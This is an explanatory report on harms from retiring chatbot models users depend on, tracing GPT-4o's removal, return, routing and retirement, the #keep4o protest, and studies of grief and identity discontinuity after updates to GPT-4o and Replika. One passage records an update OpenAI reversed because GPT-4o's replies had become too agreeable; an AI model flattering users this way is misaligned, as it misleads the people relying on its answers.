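# Harms from withdrawing or replacing a chatbot model that users depend on

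## How GPT-4o was removed, restored and retired

Companies that run AI chatbots retire older models as they release new ones. Most users barely notice, but some have built their work around a particular model, rely on it to get through the day, or have what they would call a relationship with it. These users can experience its replacement as a loss. The clearest example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered in ChatGPT from May 2024. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, restored it within days after protests, and retired it in February 2026.

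People had publicly mourned a chatbot model before GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a newsletter column from August 2025, describes a mock funeral that about 200 people held in a San Francisco warehouse on 2 August for Claude 3, a family of models from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Five days later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from a service with about 700 million weekly users.

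### The service and the model behind it

ChatGPT is a service with a website, an app, accounts, saved conversations, settings and subscription tiers. A model is the trained program that writes the replies. One service can run several models, and the company can replace one with another without changing the service's name, the look of the app or the user's old conversations. The default model is the one that answers when a user hasn't chosen one. The model picker is the menu for choosing a different model, and OpenAI decides which models appear in it and for which subscribers.

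Developers use the API (application programming interface) to send requests from their own software to a model and receive its replies. Each request must name a model. A dated snapshot is a version that OpenAI has frozen and labelled with a date, so software built on it keeps getting the same model. An alias is a name without a date, which OpenAI can point at a new version at any time. On the day GPT-4o was released, Willison (2024), a software developer, noted that the API accepted both "gpt-4o" and "gpt-4o-2024-05-13". Both names then led to the same model. By July 2026, "gpt-4o" led to a snapshot from August 2024, according to a table a developer posted in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

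OpenAI also sold API access to the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest. It did not promise that the model behind that name would stay the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* says that a similar current name, chat-latest, points to the newest model in ChatGPT and that OpenAI regularly updates the underlying model.

"GPT-4o" was always the name of a series, and a user who grieves for it is usually grieving for the model as it was during one period. People who used it in ChatGPT never picked a snapshot, and OpenAI changed the model while they were using it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 25 April 2025, the reversal of the latest update on 29 April because the replies had become too agreeable, and a change on 12 May to the system instructions, the standing text that steers a model in every conversation.

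The last term is routing, in which the service sends a message to a model other than the one the user chose. GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, also selects models automatically. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and what the user has asked for. This does not override the user's choice, because a user who selects GPT-5 is selecting the whole system. Routing does override it when someone selects GPT-4o and another model answers, which began to happen in September 2025.

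### Release, removal and return

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model takes in text, audio, images and video and can produce text, audio and images. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives its average response time to speech as 320 milliseconds, close to the pace of human conversation. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), an independent researcher's study of the protest that followed. No default in Wu's comparison lasted longer, though the comparison leaves out the original ChatGPT model.

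On Thursday 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made it the new default for all logged-in users. Paying users could still choose a model, but OpenAI described the options as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking, plus one more GPT-5 variant on the more expensive plans. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from the menu without warning. Users almost immediately filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit with complaints. Some had lost a working routine, and others wrote about the model as a presence that had helped them through depression.

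OpenAI reversed the removal within days, though accounts differ on the timing. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts the reversal within 24 hours, while Platformer reports that chief executive Sam Altman announced the model's return on the Sunday, three days after the launch. Both may be right, since *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes an early concession in a Reddit question-and-answer session. Altman said there that Plus subscribers could keep choosing GPT-4o while the company watched usage to decide how long to keep its older models. OpenAI restored the model only for paying users.

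Altman wrote on X that people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than their attachment to earlier technology, and that "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake". He presented the attachment as an observation, while the mistake he admitted concerned suddenness and workflows. According to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*, he also promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

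### Routing, then retirement

Users who selected the restored GPT-4o did not always get replies from it. According to Wu, OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that it would route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, users noticed that another model was replying in their emotional conversations with GPT-4o. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that the system might switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, and defended this as a safety measure.

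In its release notes for 3 October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had been routing the parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. It said it would now send them to an updated GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected GPT-5's automatic mode or any non-reasoning model, including GPT-4o. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but otherwise the change in tone was the only sign of a switch.

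On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, together with several other models. It said that users had wanted GPT-4o back because they needed more time to move their creative work elsewhere and preferred its warmth, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now met those needs with better personality, stronger support for creative work and controls for tone. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, a figure that campaigners dispute, and that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people use. OpenAI acknowledged that the loss would "feel frustrating for some users".

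In the announcement, OpenAI justified the retirement on grounds of product quality and low demand, not safety. By then, families had sued the company over conversations with GPT-4o, and it had elsewhere presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over that model. Safety may well have influenced the decision, with OpenAI preferring not to discuss it. In its published reasons, OpenAI did not compare the harm of keeping the model with the harm of removing it, or either harm with the cost of running it.

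On 13 February, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model picker. Users could continue their old conversations, but a newer model gave the replies. According to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans kept GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular purpose. ChatGPT's voice and image features did not change, since they run on separate models with a similar base. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the two models whose improvements it had cited, from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o.

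### What remained in the API

In its January announcement, OpenAI said there were no changes in the API "at this time". But on 17 February 2026, four days after the retirement, it removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API, as it had told developers it would in a separate notice in November. In March 2025 the company had said it planned to bring the improvements in that version to a dated model, but Wu found no dated snapshot that corresponds to the later GPT-4o. The newest snapshot is from 20 November 2024. Subscribers therefore could not use the model they had known through most of 2025 in either the app or the API.

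The older snapshots lasted longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its public list of API shutdowns, set 23 October 2026 as the last day for the first one, from May 2024. By 18 November, OpenAI had removed that snapshot from the list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with it ending on schedule, and had set 14 January 2027 as the last day for the remaining two. The table lists when the main ways to access GPT-4o closed or are due to close.

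| Route to GPT-4o | Access ends | OpenAI announced it | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | same day | none |
| ChatGPT, retirement | 13 February 2026 | 29 January 2026 | 15 days |
| API, chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 | 18 November 2025 | 91 days |
| API, snapshot of 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 22 April 2026 | 184 days |
| API, snapshots of 6 August and 20 November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 | 92 days |

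The January date may not apply to everyone. OpenAI notes that in some cases developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep a model running for themselves after its shutdown, though this option is more for businesses than for individuals.

OpenAI uses "deprecate" in two senses. In its developer documentation, a "deprecated" model still works but has an announced end date, and "shutdown" is when it stops taking requests. Altman's apology and the ChatGPT help page use "deprecate" to mean the removal itself.

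### What the campaign asked for

The protest, named #keep4o, first demanded that OpenAI keep GPT-4o as an option in both ChatGPT and the API. A Change.org petition for this began in April 2025, before the first removal, and 量子位 counted 23,930 signatures on 11 October 2026. After the routing came to light, campaigners also demanded that OpenAI stop answering with another model under GPT-4o's name. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), issued three days before the retirement, the movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promises about the model's future, including a promise of "plenty of notice".

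After OpenAI announced the retirement, some campaigners scaled back their demands. In a petition dated 2 February 2026, they asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, so that others could preserve and study it. The petition had only 472 signatures by October. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation repeated the demand for the March 2025 version, and asked OpenAI to promise publicly not to delete the weights if it would not release them. 量子位 reports no answer from the company.

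### Withdrawal, replacement and functional degradation

People on both sides speak of GPT-4o being "taken away", and the phrase covers events that differ in what they leave the user with.

Withdrawal, the broadest term, means ending users' access to a model, whether the service closes or another model takes its place. For example, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026. It recommended a successor, but software that still requested the old model would get no reply until its developer changed the code to use another one.

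In a replacement, a company withdraws a model but continues the service with a different one, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. A subscriber could continue a months-old conversation with GPT-4o and get an answer from its successor. Whether the subscriber had lost anything depends on how the new model compares with the old one for that person's purposes. OpenAI's case for the retirement depends on the claim that it compares well.

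Functional degradation is a change that leaves a system available but alters its behaviour so much that users lose what they valued in it. The routing of September 2025 fits this description for some users. GPT-4o was still in the picker, and OpenAI may not have altered the model itself, but it had changed the service around it. Very little was different for a subscriber who used GPT-4o to draft advertising copy, whereas one who turned to it late at night in distress could find that another model took over in the conversations that mattered to them. Functional degradation is harder to study than a retirement because users may not know when it began.

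These events leave open whether removing GPT-4o harmed anyone in a way that matters morally and, if it did, whether OpenAI should have counted that harm in its decision. Disappointed customers protest too, and a company that could never retire a product would have to run every old model for ever. OpenAI foresaw frustration, but many campaigners describe something closer to bereavement.

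## What users lose: a tool, a companion and a choice

The people who posted under #keep4o had different complaints. Some had lost a tool they had spent months learning to use, some had lost what felt to them like a relationship, and some objected mainly that OpenAI had made the decision for them. The campaign could combine these complaints because bringing GPT-4o back would have resolved all of them. But they have different remedies, and the evidence is better for some complaints than for others.

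### The losses in users' own words

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected posts on X from the days around the first removal. One user wrote, "I used the 4o model as my partner in my creative business", and described losing it without notice as a huge blow. Someone in this position has learned what the model does well, worked out how to phrase requests and built routines around its replies. A replacement undoes part of that work even if the new model is just as good, because the user has to learn how it behaves. If the new model is worse for the user's purpose, the loss continues even after the user has learned to work with it. Users complained of both problems, and many found GPT-5 less creative.

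Another user wrote of a character they talked to through ChatGPT, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The user could have asked GPT-5 to answer to the name Rui, but felt that someone else would be answering. This is attachment, an emotional bond with a particular chatbot that the user experiences as a relationship. A more capable successor does not repair this loss, because the user was not comparing capabilities.

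A third user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and called this a basic right. This complaint is about losing the choice, so it would apply even if the user had planned to switch to GPT-5 the following week. Restoring GPT-4o to the menu would resolve it, even if the user never selected the model again.

One person can suffer all of these losses at once. The creative professional depended on the model for income, called it a partner and resented the lack of notice. "Partner" may be just a figure of speech, but other users mixed the roles too. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre (CITP), lists "friend", "therapist", "creative partner" and "mother" among the words Reddit users chose for what they had lost.

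The losses also occur separately. A developer whose software calls a retired model snapshot may lose only a tool. People can also lose a companion by their own choice. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married man who deleted a role-play app because he was spending more and more time in it. He felt broken even though he knew the character was "just lines of code".

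### How often each loss appears

Lai retrieved the 1,482 English-language posts, from 381 accounts, that carried the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten features, such as treating the model as a companion or using it to get through more work. About 13% of posts (192) expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, roughly the loss of a tool. About 27% (402) expressed relational attachment, and 6.3% (93) expressed both. Those 93 posts made up almost half of the instrumental group but less than a quarter of the relational group.

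The 13% (192 posts) probably overstates how many posts were about work. Only 55 posts (3.7%) have the code for productivity. Lai's codebook sorts ten features under two headings, but Lai must have regrouped them for the headline counts. The codebook puts one-sided emotional bonding under instrumental dependency, and that feature alone accounts for 325 posts, well over 192. Another 143 posts have a code for "personal relevance", which means feeling respected, confident and understood. Adding these to the productivity posts gives a total close to 192. If Lai reached the figure this way, most of the "tool" posts concern how the model made people feel about themselves.

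The personal relevance code is also one of the less reliable ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two coders on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35 for personal relevance, compared with 0.67 for productivity and 0.68 for companionship. Lai prefers Gwet's AC1, which is more stable when a feature is rare, and agreement on that measure averaged 0.93. The companionship count looks fairly reliable on either measure.

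The small number of posts about lost work may understate how many people lost work. A consultant whose prompts stop working has less reason to join a hashtag campaign than someone mourning a chatbot they considered a friend, and may instead spend a bad week rebuilding the prompts.

### Loss of choice and the language of rights

Lai suspected that the loss of choice had turned private complaints into a collective protest. To test this, Lai used lists of words and phrases to identify posts that mentioned losing a choice and, separately, posts about rights, consent or user control.

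Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice in any form, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Lai reports the risk ratio, which is the first percentage divided by the second, as 1.85, meaning that rights language was nearly twice as common in the first group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.28 to 2.68. When Lai counted only explicit or coercive wording, the figures were 30.6% and 14.9%, with a ratio of 2.05 and an interval from 1.42 to 2.97.

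Lai found no similar link with the language of grief and betrayal, which appeared in 15.3% of the posts with explicit or coercive wording and 13.6% of the rest, a ratio of 1.12. The interval for that ratio runs from 0.64 to 1.96, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a fairly large one.

The result on rights rests on only 72 posts with explicit or coercive wording. In 41 of them, users said plainly that they had lost an option, and these posts mentioned rights no more often than posts in general (14.6%). The whole difference comes from the other 31, in which users chose words like "forced", and about 16 of those mentioned rights. The lists of coercive wording and rights language may also overlap. Lai kept them separate, but the first includes "removed without consent" and the second includes "consent".

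A larger problem is that the word list missed most of the posts about loss of choice. Lai's two coders also read each post and judged whether it described such a loss, and the list caught only about 12% of the posts in which they saw an explicit or coercive one. Lai's accuracy figures imply that the coders found about 340 of these posts, of which the list caught 42. That would be 23% of all the posts, not far below the share that expressed attachment. Loss of choice was therefore a much more common complaint than the figure of 72 implies, and Lai's comparison group includes many posts that made it. Since the coders had also judged rights language by reading the posts, comparing their two sets of judgements would have been a better test.

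Lai explains the link by reactance, the psychological theory that people who feel that someone is restricting their freedom try to regain it, and resist harder when the restriction is blunt. This is plausible, and if it is right, some of the anger would have followed any forced change, however good the new model. But posts from a single week can't establish it. People who already think about companies in political terms might be more likely to write both "forced" and "rights". Lai says in the methods that the figures are associations, so the data don't support the claim in the conclusion that the removal of choice was a "key catalyst" of the protest.

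### Reasons given over eight months

Wu covers far more posts than Lai, but in less depth. The sample has 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between 1 August 2025 and 31 March 2026. It excludes replies, which made up 40% of Lai's sample. A language model, GPT-4o mini, coded the posts using Wu's written rules. It labelled 57,419 posts as clear enough to classify and identified an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, or for objecting to its removal, in 22,879 of them. Each post could have up to two reasons, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

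| Reason | What it covers | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | Emotional support, a sense of safety, attachment, losing a bond | 36.7% |
| Interaction style and response quality | Warmth, humour, grasp of context | 30.6% |
| User rights and legitimacy | Consent, fair treatment, what paying users could expect | 29.2% |
| Lack of equivalent alternatives | Newer or rival models fall short | 28.2% |
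| Public value and social ethics | Accessibility, equality, wider social benefit | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and collaborative history | Help with work, study or daily life, shared routines | 11.4% |
| Other explicit reasons | Anything else, such as commercial value | 1.6% |

The order is broadly the same as Lai's, with the relationship well ahead of practical help. The two overlap here too, as 63% of the posts that mentioned personalised support or a history of working together also mentioned trust and the relationship. Objections based on rights were the most likely to appear alone, in 34% of the posts that made them, so some campaigners objected to the loss of choice without mentioning a bond.

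The 36.7% is a share of the posts that gave reasons, not of users, and equals about 15% of all the posts Wu could classify. It is also an imprecise measure of grief. The category includes people who valued the model's emotional support, and it misses some grief because Wu did not count "I miss 4o" as a reason unless the user added why the loss mattered.

Only 1,331 posts, or 2.3% of those Wu could classify, were mainly about alternatives and how to move to them, though others may have mentioned the subject. Wu takes this, together with the 28.2% who saw no equivalent, to mean that users doubted whether replacement was possible. Lai also saw few accounts of moving elsewhere, and suggests that users thought of their companion as tied to OpenAI's service. Another possible explanation is that people who were happy with a different model had little reason to post under #keep4o.

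Wu, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, describes the reliability checks as unfinished. So far they cover the coding of reasons but not the coding of themes, on which the 2.3% depends. Five language models and one person who had not helped to write the rules recoded 200 posts. Agreement among the models, measured by a version of kappa for several coders, ranged from 0.64 to 0.76 across the six main reasons. Between the person and the majority of the models, kappa was 0.62 for trust and relational continuity, 0.80 for lack of equivalent alternatives and 0.52 for personalised support. These figures are respectable for short and often sarcastic posts, but they are too low to justify a decimal place, so "roughly a third" is a safer reading of 36.7%.

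The mix of complaints also varies with who is posting. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, nearly all from X, and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to a more interdependent sense of self in Japan, but did not test this, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Naito and GPT-5 coded the posts and disagreed on 27 of the 150. That is 82% raw agreement, so the kappa of 0.82 that Naito reports appears to be raw agreement, not kappa. Still, the gap is wide enough that an English-only sample is a poor guide to users elsewhere.

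### What the posts cannot show

Someone deciding whether to retire a model would want to know the prevalence of attachment, meaning the share of a given group of users who show it in a given period. A campaign hashtag can't be used to estimate this, because the people who care most are the most likely to post. Wu's 6,270 accounts would be fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time of the first removal. But others may have grieved without posting, perhaps out of embarrassment, so this isn't a count of everyone affected.

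The percentage of posts that expressed attachment also doesn't show what percentage of people expressed it. The ten busiest accounts in Lai's sample wrote 416 posts, more than the 402 that expressed attachment. The percentage alone doesn't rule out that those ten accounts wrote all 402, though nobody suggests they did. More than half of the accounts posted only once. Lai also kept posts from organisations and automated accounts, so even a share of accounts would not exactly match a share of people.

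The users were also trying to change OpenAI's decision. Of the 598 replies in Lai's sample, 231 went to Sam Altman's account. Wanting to persuade him gave people a reason to use their strongest words, even if their feelings were real.

The posts also don't show how anyone fared afterwards. Lai's sample ends a week after the removal, and paying users had the model back by then. Wu tracked a hashtag for eight months but not individual users, so an account that went quiet might belong to someone who had recovered, given up or left X. Finding out whether anyone's mental health changed requires measuring the same people over time.

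### Grief, dependence and addiction-like use

Distress at losing a chatbot could be a sign of at least three conditions, which have different implications for whether and how a company should withdraw a model. Journalists and campaigners tend to treat them as one.

Grief is a painful reaction to losing someone or something a person was attached to. It isn't a disorder, and it differs from disappointment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which users of Replika, a companion app, rated how they would feel if they lost their chatbot, a pet, or a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. They expected to mourn the chatbot more than anything else except the pet, but they didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing it than by losing the rest. The ratings show that people can tell the two feelings apart, but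 they don't show how GPT-4o's users felt, because they are predictions by users of an app built for companionship.

Dependence is reliance on a model for work, daily coping or emotional support, with or without attachment. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The LLM-D12, which appears in English in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026), scores instrumental and relationship dependency separately. A typical instrumental item is "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) found that people who used a chatbot several times a day scored higher on instrumental dependency than people who used one less than daily, but the groups did not differ on relationship dependency. Overall frequency of use was still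 related to both scores, so heavy use may indicate that someone has formed a bond, but less clearly than it indicates practical reliance.

Use is addiction-like when a person has lost control over it and it is damaging the rest of their life. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) lists six features that researchers commonly look for: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, they use it to change their mood, they need more and more of it, they feel bad when they stop, it causes conflict, and they relapse after quitting. The paper also cites other scholars' warning that frequent use is not harmful unless it causes distress or impairment. The man who deleted his role-play app described something close to this pattern, followed by grief.

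Researchers don't agree on where dependence ends and addiction begins. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that some researchers treat the words as synonyms, while others reserve "addiction" for much more severe harm. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), a psychiatrist's review, does not propose problematic chatbot use as a formal diagnosis. Critics cited in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) doubt the idea of chatbot addiction because they see too little evidence of impairment.

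All three conditions can cause distress when access ends, which makes them hard to tell apart. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) quotes an item from an existing dependence scale, "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots", but a person who was grieving or using a chatbot compulsively might agree with it just as readily. Distinguishing the conditions requires information about the person's life before the removal and how they respond to a substitute. An adequate successor should help someone who depends on a model for a task or for calming down at night, but it may do little for someone mourning a particular companion. Losing access may be what a person with addiction-like use needs, even if it hurts at first.

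The #keep4o posts are direct evidence that users expressed grief. One user in Lai's sample wrote of being "in full grief mode" and of wishing for a chance to say goodbye. The evidence of dependence is weaker. Some users said they relied on GPT-4o for their business or to cope with anxiety and depression, but nobody checked how they managed without it. The posts provide almost no evidence for or against addiction-like use. Neither Lai nor Wu coded for loss of control or for damage to the rest of a user's life, and campaigners had good reason not to mention either. Users protested against stigma, including being described as addicted or delusional, in about 13% of the posts in which Wu found a specific demand or objection. These protests don't establish whether their use was compulsive, because compulsive users could have written the same farewells as other users.

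## When a changed chatbot is felt as a lost companion

In August 2025, users lost GPT-4o and got GPT-5, a newer and more capable model, in the same app. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* quotes a student from Lai's sample of posts, who told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

The student complained that the chatbot was no longer the same one after the change, not that it was worse. This perception, called identity discontinuity, could explain why a better model doesn't console users who were attached to the old one. The best evidence on whether this perception drives their grief comes from Replika, which changed abruptly in 2023.

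### How one chatbot becomes particular

New users of Replika or ChatGPT all start with much the same program, which becomes personal to each of them through months of conversation. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, point out that human relationships deepen as people accumulate shared history, because each meeting builds on earlier ones. They thought chatbots were poor at this. In one analysis they cite, Replika users complained of having to remind their companions of basic facts such as the user's name. Much of the shared history must then have been in the user's memory, and a consistent manner in the chatbot would have helped the user feel that the same companion was answering each day.

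Rocha (2025), in *We Share an Unbreakable Bond*, studied a Reddit community of 79,000 Replika members and found that the chatbot seems most real to them when its language is informal, specific and emotional, with slang, jokes and even typing mistakes. Certain words trigger scripted replies, and when one of these sounds formal or legal, users attribute it to the company instead of the companion. Users of general-purpose chatbots make a related distinction. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and over 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, reports that people form their idea of a companion partly from its supposed agency and partly from how much autonomy the platform allows it. Someone who thinks this way may blame an unwelcome change on the company and believe the companion is still there underneath.

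Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, offers a theory of how users decide whether a changed system is still the same one. Over a long relationship, Ru proposes, the user forms a mental picture of this particular agent from three kinds of trait:

- Embodied-perceptual traits, such as voice, face and way of moving, let the user recognise it.
- Psychological-behavioural traits are its usual manner, including its humour, emotional style and goals.
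- Relational-autobiographical traits are what it is to this user, such as the events they have shared, their private routines and its role as partner or colleague.

After a change, the user compares the system with their earlier picture of it. Ru suggests that users give some traits more weight than others in this comparison. A trait's weight, which Ru calls its identity diagnosticity, is how much a change in it affects whether the user judges the companion to be the same. Weights can grow with use, so a greeting that meant nothing in the first week may define the companion a year later. A familiar voice might make up for a slightly different sense of humour, but if several heavily weighted traits change at once, the user may feel that the companion has become someone else. Ru also expects people to accept a change more easily if they chose it or see it as a repair rather than a replacement.

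When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, it kept ChatGPT's voices and users' saved conversations but changed the manner of the written replies. On Ru's account, a user who judged sameness mainly by manner could conclude that the companion was gone, even though the record of the relationship survived. Better reasoning or coding would not help make the new model the same companion, except for someone whose bond was partly about doing that work together.

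Ru developed this theory for robots and other AI systems with bodies, uses chatbots only as related evidence, and says that no experiment has tested the whole chain. Some of the support comes from research on people. In a 2021 study that Ru cites, spouses caring for people with dementia felt less continuity in the relationship when there were communication difficulties and challenging behaviour, but overall cognitive decline had no significant association with that feeling. This fits the idea that people track manner more closely than ability. A researcher could choose the theory's weights afterwards to fit almost any reaction, although Ru says it would count against the theory if the weights explained nothing beyond familiarity, attachment and overall similarity.

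### Replika's change in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka, the company that runs the app, responded by removing erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere and without warning. Chatbots that had taken part in it now answered "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February return to the old version.

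De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used this episode to study what companies can do to users who have bonded with a chatbot. They first asked 101 Replika users, recruited from Reddit communities, to rate their chatbot and seven other people or things, including a stranger and a favourite app, on closeness, support and satisfaction. The chatbot scored above everything except a close family member. The paper's abstract says it scored above users' "best human friend", but the survey only asked about "your close friend". These respondents felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so they may have had weaker ties to people than most people do.

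In the survey of expected losses mentioned earlier, 120 other Replika users rated how much they would mourn each loss. On average, they gave 75 points out of 100 for a pet, 64 for the chatbot and 47 for a favourite brand. The difference between chatbot and brand is conventionally considered medium (Cohen's *d* = 0.57, the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores). The gap in expected disappointment was smaller, with 75 points for the chatbot and 64 for the brand. Replika's chief executive helped advertise the survey in the company's channels, which probably attracted loyal customers.

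To study the real event, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023 and used automatic classifiers to label their tone and emotion. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The negative share of all posts rose from about 25% to 38%. To rule out a seasonal pattern, the team made the same comparison for 2022, when the negative share barely changed. The rise in 2023 was 12 percentage points larger than in 2022 (*d* = 1.12). A different update in June 2023 produced no such rise.

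Those effect sizes compare days, not people, so a *d* above 1 means only that the days after the change were clearly gloomier than the days before. That could happen even if most users were only mildly upset. The number of posts also quadrupled, from 93 a day to 374, and nobody followed the same users over time, so some of the shift may come from unhappy people who had rarely posted before.

The posts do contain grief. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the classifier had labelled as sad, and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 tied it to the total loss of the user's Replika. Posts with words from a mental-health list, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts. Such posts are serious even in small numbers. Posts with the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. According to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden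 tener impacto* (2026), De Freitas was struck that people used the language of mourning and not of customer complaints, but the counts show plenty of both.

The posts also don't establish why people were sad. Luka had taken away a feature that people had paid for, which made the chatbots reject them. That rejection could have hurt even if people felt that the chatbot's identity hadn't changed. De Freitas and colleagues compare the experience to a divorce, but someone whose spouse suddenly leaves usually knows that the spouse is still the same person.

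### Experiments with imagined updates

The same team ran experiments to separate these explanations. In the first, 320 users of AI companions imagined an update. Some read that it had changed nothing, and others that their companion had turned cold and now rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version. Without that option, users rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100 if the companion had turned cold and 8 if nothing had changed. With the option, expected mourning after the cold update was lower, at 39 (*d* = 0.44), but still well above the 16 reported when nothing had changed. OpenAI gave paying users a similar option in August 2025, and the experiment suggests that it would have reduced their distress but not removed it.

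The second experiment is closer to the case of a more capable successor. This time 302 companion users imagined one of three updates:

| Imagined update | Identity discontinuity (out of 100) | Mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Much better at language and at staying on topic | 46 | 21 |
| Able to talk to thousands of users at once and love hundreds of them | 57 | 40 |

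Better language skills alone made the companion seem considerably less like the same one (*d* = 1.18) but raised mourning by only 8 points (*d* = 0.36). Mourning was much higher when the improvement also made the relationship less exclusive (*d* = 1.01), even though users in that group agreed that the new version was technically more capable. So a perceived change of identity doesn't seem to cause much grief unless users also feel that the relationship is worse. A company that improved a model's abilities without changing its manner might therefore upset few people, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in both.

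De Freitas and colleagues argue that updates lead to mourning and devaluation (thinking less of the new version) through identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion is now a different one. They tested this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a middle step. For the cold companion, they estimate that 31 points of mourning (95% confidence interval 23 to 39) and 37 points of devaluation (30 to 44) passed through identity discontinuity. But users answered the questions about identity, mourning and devaluation on the same page, in random order. Someone who hated the imagined update could have given high scores to all of them, and the analysis can't show whether the sense of a different companion caused the grief or the grief affected the judgement of identity. Random assignment does establish that the described update changed people's answers,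 but the order of the steps in between is still a reasonable hypothesis.

### GPT-5 as a second case

In 2026, De Freitas and colleagues published a larger version of the research in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It added the launch of GPT-5 as a second natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that lets them compare before and after. They analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change, and seven surveys of 1,452 people. A language model classified the posts, and two of the researchers checked 350 by hand. The Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) gives the main percentages, and El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?* gives the effect sizes.

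| Measure | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Rise in sadness (*d*) | 2.67 | 1.41 |
| Rise in signs of poor mental health (*d*) | 1.72 | 0.63 |
| Mentions of mental health among posts about losing an attachment | about 20% | about 15% |

Users in both communities wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". GPT-4o's users wrote this even though OpenAI had not removed a sexual feature and sold ChatGPT as a general assistant. Their reaction was weaker than that of Replika's users. Replika's users were mostly sad, whereas ChatGPT's were more often angry and surprised, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se po aktualizaci začala chovat jinak*. Many people on a ChatGPT forum use it for work or study and would have had practical reasons to be annoyed, so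 the 13-point rise in negative posts reflects the reception of GPT-5 as a whole, including grief.

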